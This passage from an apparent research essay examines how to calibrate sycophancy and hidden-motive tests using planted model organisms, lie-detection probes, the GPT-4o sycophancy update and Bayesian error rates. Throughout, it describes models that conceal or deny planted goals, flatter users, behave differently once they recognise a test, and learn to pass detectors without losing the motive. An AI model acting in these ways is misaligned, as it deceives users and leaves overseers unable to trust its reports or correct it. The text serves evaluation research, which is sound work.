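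The adapter did less well with an approval motive than these percentages might suggest. On the open-source copy of Anthropic's reward-model sycophant, it brought out 16 of the 52 planned behaviours in 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 by generalising. But it never said that it was trying to please reward models. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, which may be why it reported separate behaviours but not the motive behind them. An auditor who set a threshold for the number of odd behaviours might flag this model, but one who required it to report the motive would pass it.

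Even plain self-reports vary with the base model. Cooney and colleagues asked models with no planted behaviours whether they had various AuditBench behaviours. Llama 3.3 70B falsely reported uncritical praise of Anthropic researchers on 8 of 40 questions, while one newer Qwen model did so on one question and another on none. A 10% threshold would wrongly flag the Llama model but pass both Qwen models.

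When asked whether it aimed to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, the unmodified Llama said yes and the Llama version of the reward-model sycophant said no. Each model gave the same answer again when asked about a hidden goal related to how it is scored. These are only two questions, but both results were the reverse of the truth, and no threshold adjustment would correct that.

### Why planted motives may be easier to find

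Researchers usually plant a trait by training a model on a small body of text about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this changes the model's internal activity even on unrelated text. They compared 33 models trained this way with their starting models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random passages. Words decoded from the average difference in activity often pointed to the subject of the training. When the researchers added this difference to a trained model's activity as it wrote, it produced text resembling its training data.

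They then gave these clues to an AI agent tasked with working out what each organism had learned. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. A test tuned on such organisms could have a low false-negative rate because it detects traces that a production model wouldn't have. The leaked training text that Arcadia Alignment found in AuditBench models would help a tester in the same way. About half of the completions that mentioned the fictional model or its developer for no reason also described the organism's planted quirk as an established fact.

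*The Model Organism Lottery* tested whether more realistic training makes a planted trait harder to identify. It planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters each. To control for implant strength, it adjusted the training until the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally often. It then tried to identify the quirks with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

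In one method, the researchers added the quirk to the preference data that the developer had originally used to train the model. In another, they trained a clean model from a different family on an organism's ordinary answers. These "students" had the quirk but were never trained on the original training text. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms, 16.3% in students and 10.8% in organisms made by the first method. Any threshold between 16.3% and 41.1% would flag a typical directly trained organism and pass a typical student, although the two behave alike.

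Mixing unrelated material into the training data is an easier way to remove the traces. Minder and colleagues found that it mostly worked, though it sometimes weakened the implant. Later studies had worse results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. In all six of their comparisons, adding it made the organisms' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, and the organisms trained without it had hardly any readable traces to remove.

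A trait isn't always harder to detect in a more natural organism. Among Wang and colleagues' models with a racial bias in medical decisions, those that had kept more medical knowledge showed more signs of the bias in their internal activity. But among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept better conversational ability showed fewer signs. Researchers therefore can't adjust a threshold from damaged organisms by a standard amount to suit healthy ones.

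Many of the best results also come from comparing an organism with the model it started from. For a production model, the only starting model available for comparison may be a pretrained version that differs in many ways unrelated to flattery. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, methods that examined the organism alone generally did worse and ranked the training recipes differently.

### Why planted motives may be harder to find

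Some planted models have been trained in ways that a production model probably hasn't, such as AuditBench's training against confession. A production model that developed an approval motive by accident may never have learned to hide it from an auditor. It might flatter users openly or, if asked, say that it wanted a good rating. A false-negative rate measured on models trained not to confess would then be too high for production models.

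But ordinary training can teach concealment too, if it removes only the flattery that graders notice. Cooney and colleagues point out that organism builders have far less computing power and data than the developers of leading models, and may not be able to match the pressure to evade detection that full-scale training creates. Using only organisms with verified motives also excludes the best-hidden motives. The bias could therefore run in either direction, and a developer who knows only that the organisms were "adversarially trained" can't tell which.

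### Models that perform for researchers

A model with an approval motive might try to please the people testing it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that this explains some apparent scheming in safety experiments. On this account, a model that behaves badly when told that nobody is watching may have inferred that it is in an experiment and be producing the interesting result it expects the researchers to want.

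In the paper, models still classified between 15% and 55% of cases as tests when a system prompt described the conversation as real. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with everyday writing. Model versions that reason before answering were 9 to 31 points better at identifying tests than versions that don't.

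These results support the first half of the explanation better than the second. The models correctly suspected that the prompts were tests, but recognising a test doesn't imply a wish to please whoever wrote it. The evidence of motive comes from the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b as it read another model's responses from an earlier experiment. Activity associated with ratings was higher when the responses came from monitored conversations, and this difference was about three times as large as for any other group of features. But gpt-oss-20b had not chosen those responses. The paper concludes that current methods can't distinguish sycophancy from scheming in such experiments.

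If the explanation is even partly right, sycophancy tests have an unusual problem, because the trait they measure also distorts the measurement. A model may exaggerate its sycophancy if it thinks the researcher hopes to find it, or suppress it if it thinks the researcher wants a well-behaved model. Suppose a production model would flatter users in 20% of its answers, but recognises half the prompts as tests and suppresses four-fifths of its flattery on those. It would score 12%, and a test that flags scores above 12% would pass it. Organisms with the same 20% rate, built on an older model that seldom recognises tests, would score close to 20%, and the test would flag them.

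If all production models suppressed flattery by the same proportion, their scores would be closer together, but a lower threshold would still help. If models with an approval motive suppressed it more than the others, the test could fail to distinguish the two groups.

### What each kind of organism can support

How far an error rate measured on model organisms applies to other models depends partly on the organisms' purpose. The blog post *on model organisms 1* distinguishes studying an intervention to show its effects from studying a model with a certain property to learn about that property in other models. It credits Francis Rhys Ward with a fuller taxonomy of three types.

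| Type | Purpose | Example | What a test's results on it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the problem at least as hard as the real one | AuditBench's concealing models | A lower limit on sensitivity, if the organisms really are harder to detect |
| Natural | Show what a realistic training process produces | Models that learn to cheat when training rewards it | An estimate for models from similar training, if someone can establish their motives |
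| Constructed | Create the trait directly in order to study it | A model trained to please its grader | Evidence that the test responds to the trait in at least one form |

Worst-case organisms could support the most useful inference. If a test catches 90% of models that hide their motive better than any production model would, it should catch at least 90% of production models with the motive. But that condition is hard to establish. AuditBench's models resist confession, which makes them harder to catch than a naive production model, but some also leak their training text, which makes them easier to catch. A test could catch them through the leak and still miss a production model that hides its motive less well but has no such text to leak.

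Natural organisms, such as Redwood Research's reward hackers, are trained more like real systems than constructed organisms are, but their labels are less clear. Ward suggests building several constructed organisms by independent methods, because a behaviour that appears in all of them is more likely to appear in a real system. By the same reasoning, a threshold that gives similar error rates on document-trained, distilled and integrated organisms is more credible than one that has worked on only one type.

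None of the three types gives a false-positive rate for production models. That rate depends on the scores of production models that lack the approval motive, and the false confessions show that a clean control made from Llama is a poor guide to those scores.

Some evidence favours transfer. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, although these were trained quite differently from the models on which the adapter learned. Across 31 open models, Cooney and colleagues found that all their detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. If the trend continues, the strongest production models might be easier to test than planted models. However, the trend comes only from prompted lies, on which detectors looked far better than on trained lies.

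The case against transfer is stronger for the threshold itself. Scores changed substantially when researchers altered the base model, the way they planted the trait or the data used to build the detector, and the size of the change was hard to predict. Some tests still ranked models usefully, but far fewer kept the same error rates at the same cutoff. Cooney and colleagues set out the argument needed to get from a detector's measured false-negative rate to a claim such as "this model is less than 5% likely to believe it has a certain goal". They don't expect that anyone can currently make that argument with high confidence.

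A test's failure on planted models may carry over to production models better than its success. If the test misses planted models that flatter users often, leave readable traces and were not trained to conceal the motive, there is little reason to expect it to find a fainter motive in a production model. If it catches all of them, it may have relied on features that a production model lacks. Testing more recipes for planting the motive would show how much the error rate varies among planted models. But production models are not a random draw from those recipes, so the error rate on production models could fall outside that range.

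## Recalibrating the test for a production model

A developer who doesn't know whether a production model has an approval motive can still learn how the test behaves on that model. The developer can plant motives in copies of it, reset the threshold on harmless answers, follow the score through training, and compare it with the scores of releases already found to be sycophantic. Each step rests on an assumption that nobody can fully check. (Calculations in this section are illustrations unless the text credits them to a source.)

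### Planting motives in copies of the model

Organisms built on an older open-weight model may score differently from a production model because the base models differ. The developer can remove that difference by training implants of several measured strengths into copies of the production model, along with sham-trained controls.

Suppose the unmodified model scores 11, and copies with 10, 20 and 30 points of added sycophancy score 15, 19 and 23. The score rises by 0.4 for each point added, so the test responds to a planted motive in this model. If the strongest implant had barely changed the score, a pass would have been very weak evidence that the production model lacks such a motive.

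The copies can't show how much of the original score of 11 comes from an approval motive. If a clean version of this model would score 5, the extra 6 points correspond to a natural motive of about 15 points. If a clean version would score 11, there is no motive. Chemists use a similar method when they add known amounts of a substance to a sample to work out how much it already contained. That works only if a sample with none of the substance gives a reading of zero, whereas a model with no approval motive can still score above zero on a sycophancy test.

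The sham-trained copies also inherit any motive that the production model already has, so the developer can't use them to measure a false-positive rate and needs clean models from elsewhere.

### Resetting the threshold on harmless agreement

Another approach is to set the threshold using answers where seeking approval and being helpful lead to the same reply, such as when a user says something true and the model confirms it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) has suitable sycophancy examples, which come in pairs. The user states the true value of a fact in one and a false value in the other, and the assistant gives the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." Only agreement with the false claim counts as sycophantic. The paper keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, because a model that doesn't know the answer may agree out of ignorance.

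Since the replies in a pair are identical, a detector can't separate them by tone. A developer could score the replies to true claims, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, and expect to flag about 5% of harmless agreement. They would then count how many replies to false claims score above it.

This assumes that harmless answers lack whatever the test measures. That is true if the test measures agreement with falsehoods, but it may be untrue if the test measures a motive, because an approval motive may be just as strong when the user is right. Suppose a detector of approval-seeking gives a clean model's answers an average score of 5 and those of a model with the motive an average of 17, whether the user's claim is true or false, with a standard deviation of 4. If the threshold were reset to each model's own 95th percentile, it would be about 11.6 for the clean model and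 23.6 for the other. The detector would then flag 5% of answers from both, which would hide the motive completely.

### How the FIBS thresholds fared

In the most extensive recent trial of thresholds set on honest answers, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) trained probes to detect lying. They used 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant says something it knows to be false. In most of them, the conversation or common knowledge reveals the truth. The most elaborate probe, called axial, is a small neural network that reads a model's activity at six layers, across all of the last user message and the reply.

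The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on honest examples kept out of training. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, a trait that nobody planted for research, and the researchers applied the same threshold to it. On Qwen models with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, the axial probe and a simpler probe flagged 86% to 100% of these falsehoods and at most 4% of honest answers. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same procedure flagged most of the honest answers too.

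A second trial was closer to sycophancy. The researchers gave models a hint that pushed them away from an answer they had given ten times out of ten, then asked whether they would have answered the same way without it. The intended false-positive rate was 5% throughout. On the larger models, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and 0% to 7% of the honest answers. On the two smallest models, it and another probe flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers.

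The political results also come from easy cases. An LLM judge rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and the researchers kept only the clearest cases, excluding 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers came from 2 to 22 questions per model, so the error rates are less certain than the number of answers suggests.

For planted traits, the researchers used eight LoRA organisms built on one Qwen model, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each organism denies a hidden goal. The researchers set a separate threshold for each organism so that at most 2% of its honest denials of goals it didn't have were false positives.

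| What the organism hides | AUROC | Lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 94% |
| An animal-welfare agenda | 0.94 | 50% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Favouring itself when comparing assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
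| Doing badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% |

The median detection rate was 40%, although the median AUROC was 0.91. In a comparison designed to match Cooney and colleagues' more closely, the axial probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the best of their earlier probes. But a probe that separates lies well on average can still leave many of them below a strict threshold. The probe had a higher AUROC on the self-favouring organism than on the one that assumes its user is a woman, yet it caught far fewer of the self-favouring organism's lies.

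A developer could set the threshold for a production model the same way, by asking it about goals it almost certainly lacks, such as promoting a company that doesn't exist. The denials would be honest, but they might not score like an honest denial of wanting approval, because whether a model wants approval is a vaguer question.

The probe's results also depended on context. When Hollinsworth and colleagues first had the praise organism give an example of its biased feedback, the AUROC for its later denials rose from 0.91 to 0.99. The organism that promotes a cloud company does so only when its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged 2% of the same denials. That may be correct, since the model doesn't pursue the goal in that setting, but an auditor who tested only with that prompt would have passed the model.

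All these figures are counts of answers from a small number of models. The probes also test for statements that a model believes to be false, so they could miss an approval motive that leads a model to give selective but truthful praise.

### Following the score through training

A developer with saved checkpoints can look for a rise in score during training, as in the o3 study, without deciding what counts as a high score. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models during training as well as after deployment. Comparing checkpoints assumes that the test measures the same thing at each one, which may not hold if later versions recognise tests more often.

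The forum user peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude a task that tempted them to cheat, in a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer version's rate was therefore 23 percentage points lower than the older one's without the line, and 46 points lower with it. A developer who used only the labelled task would have seen twice the improvement, partly because the newer version responded to the label.

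Adding the same implant at an early and a late checkpoint would help reveal such changes. If the implant raised the early checkpoint's score by 8 but the late one's by only 4, the test would have lost half its response. A motive could then have grown without changing the score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The comparison with known sycophantic releases needs models whose sycophancy was discovered without the test. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

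The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

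Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. That reaction was a poor safeguard, because a model that flatters people is likely to get good ratings from them.

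OpenAI wrote that the model "aimed to please the user", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Both descriptions suggest a motive, but the published evidence shows only behaviour and a plausible cause. Rewarding agreeable answers could have taught the model to seek good ratings, or just to give agreeable answers. The post-mortem describes no experiment to distinguish these two possibilities, such as telling the model that a user rewards bluntness.

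The update is therefore a good positive example for a test of sycophantic behaviour, but its label is unknown for a test of motive. It is best compared with the version it replaced, since the two share most of their training. A behavioural test should score the update higher. A useless test would also do so half the time, but it would order five such pairs correctly only about 3% of the time. Even five correct pairs like this one would mostly show that the test detects conspicuous sycophancy, since users noticed the update's sycophancy within days.

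Rates measured on other released models can supply more comparisons. Jiang and colleagues found that all eight closed models they tested switched their answers to suit the user in at most 17.5% of cases, while only two of the nine open models stayed that low. But more capable models also switched less, so a test that detected weak ability instead of sycophancy could still rank the models correctly. Pooled over all models, the rate was 39% on education and 7% on the environment, so comparisons also need the same mix of topics.

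### What a flag or a pass then means

To turn error rates into the chance that a flagged model has the motive, the developer also needs a prior, meaning the probability of the motive before the test. By Bayes' rule,

probability after a flag = prior × sensitivity / [prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

probability after a pass = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-positive rate)]

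If the prior probability of an approval motive is 10%, then 100 of 1,000 production models would have it. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would flag 80 of those models and 90 of the 900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model has the motive is therefore 80/170, or 47%. The test would pass 20 models with the motive and 810 without it, so the probability falls to 20/830, or 2.4%, for a model that passes.

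| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Probability of the motive after a flag | Probability of the motive after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 26% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 9.0% |

When a test has flagged none of only ten clean models, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 26%. If the rate were that high, a flag would raise the probability of a motive only to 25%. In the last row, the motive is so weak that the test detects it only a fifth of the time, so a pass lowers the probability only from 10% to 9%.

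If strong and weak approval motives were equally common, and the test detected 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, a model that passed would have a 5.8% probability of having an approval motive. Four-fifths of the motives the test missed would be weak.

The 10% prior is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. With the error rates in the top row, a flagged model has a 14% probability of having an approval motive if the prior is 2%, and 77% if the prior is 30%.

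Sampling error adds more uncertainty. A check that flagged 32 of 40 implanted models and 4 of 40 clean ones would have exactly the rates in the top row, with 95% intervals of 64% to 91% for sensitivity and 3% to 24% for the false-positive rate. The probability that a flagged model has the approval motive would then range from 23%, using the least favourable ends of both intervals, to 78%, using the most favourable.

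### When the calibration expires

These calculations assume that the production model has never been trained or selected to pass the test. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model and releases one that passes. If all ten share a motive from the same training data, and the test independently has an 80% chance of catching each one, at least one will pass 89% of the time. At least one of ten clean variants would almost always pass. Finding a variant that passes therefore lowers the probability of the motive only from 10% to 9%, rather than to the 2.4% in the original calculation.

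Training against the test can do more damage if it leaves the motive in place, as Højmark and colleagues warn. Suppose that such training removes the motive from half of the 100 models that have it and teaches the other 50 to pass, so that all 1,000 models pass. A model that passes now has a 5% chance of having the motive, about twice what the old error rates imply. The test's sensitivity has fallen to zero, but no one could tell that from the production models' scores.

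New test questions help if the model has only memorised the old ones. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training. But a model that has learned that graders dislike flattery can apply that lesson to new questions too.

To measure the test's new sensitivity, researchers need fresh organisms that have been through the same corrective training or selection as the production model. They must again confirm each organism's motive without using the test. Organisms used to design or adjust the test can't be used to measure its sensitivity, so each round of adjustment requires another held-out set.

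### What 2026 system cards disclose

The executive summary and alignment overview of Anthropic's September card give no sensitivity or false-positive rate for a sycophancy test, measured on models with a planted motive. They describe behavioural tests, probes of the model's internal activity, reviews of training data and monitoring of staff use. Anthropic acknowledges thin coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together, and reports that outside evaluators had recently caught incidents that its own evaluations had missed.

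The summary also states that attempts to get around safety controls appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure includes only the attempts that monitoring caught. If monitoring catches only half of them, the true rate is twice the detected rate.

Anthropic's summary for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise reports a drop in the model's sycophancy without giving an error rate for the test. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Such experience could include models with planted motives, but readers can't learn from a verbal judgement how often a test missed them.

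In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored high enough to indicate that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by the model, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026). The forum post that reports these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Nobody can correct a sycophancy score for this awareness without knowing the size and direction of that change.

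Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which alignment evaluations it had built after training. In the change log, it also warned that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. That caution is sound, but it leaves out how large a failure rate the evaluations could have missed.

### A minimum reporting list

Six entries would let readers recalculate a test's error rates and judge which models those rates apply to. The examples below describe the invented check with 40 implanted and 40 clean models.

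| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Counts by model | The test flagged 32 of 40 implanted models and 4 of 40 clean ones, with 16 runs on each model combined into one verdict |
| Dose range | 20 to 50 points of excess sycophancy, measured on separate prompts; the test flagged 5, 8, 9 and 10 of the ten models at doses of 20, 30, 40 and 50 |
| Controls | 40 sham-trained models with the same amount of training on neutral text; untouched models listed separately |
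| Threshold rule | Flag any score above 12, a cutoff fixed on other models before anyone saw these labels |
| Intervals | Sensitivity 64% to 91% and false-positive rate 3% to 24%, treating models as independent; wider if models with the same base behave alike |
| Base model | Ten named open-weight models, each used for four implanted models and four controls; for the production model, its exact version and any training or selection against the test |
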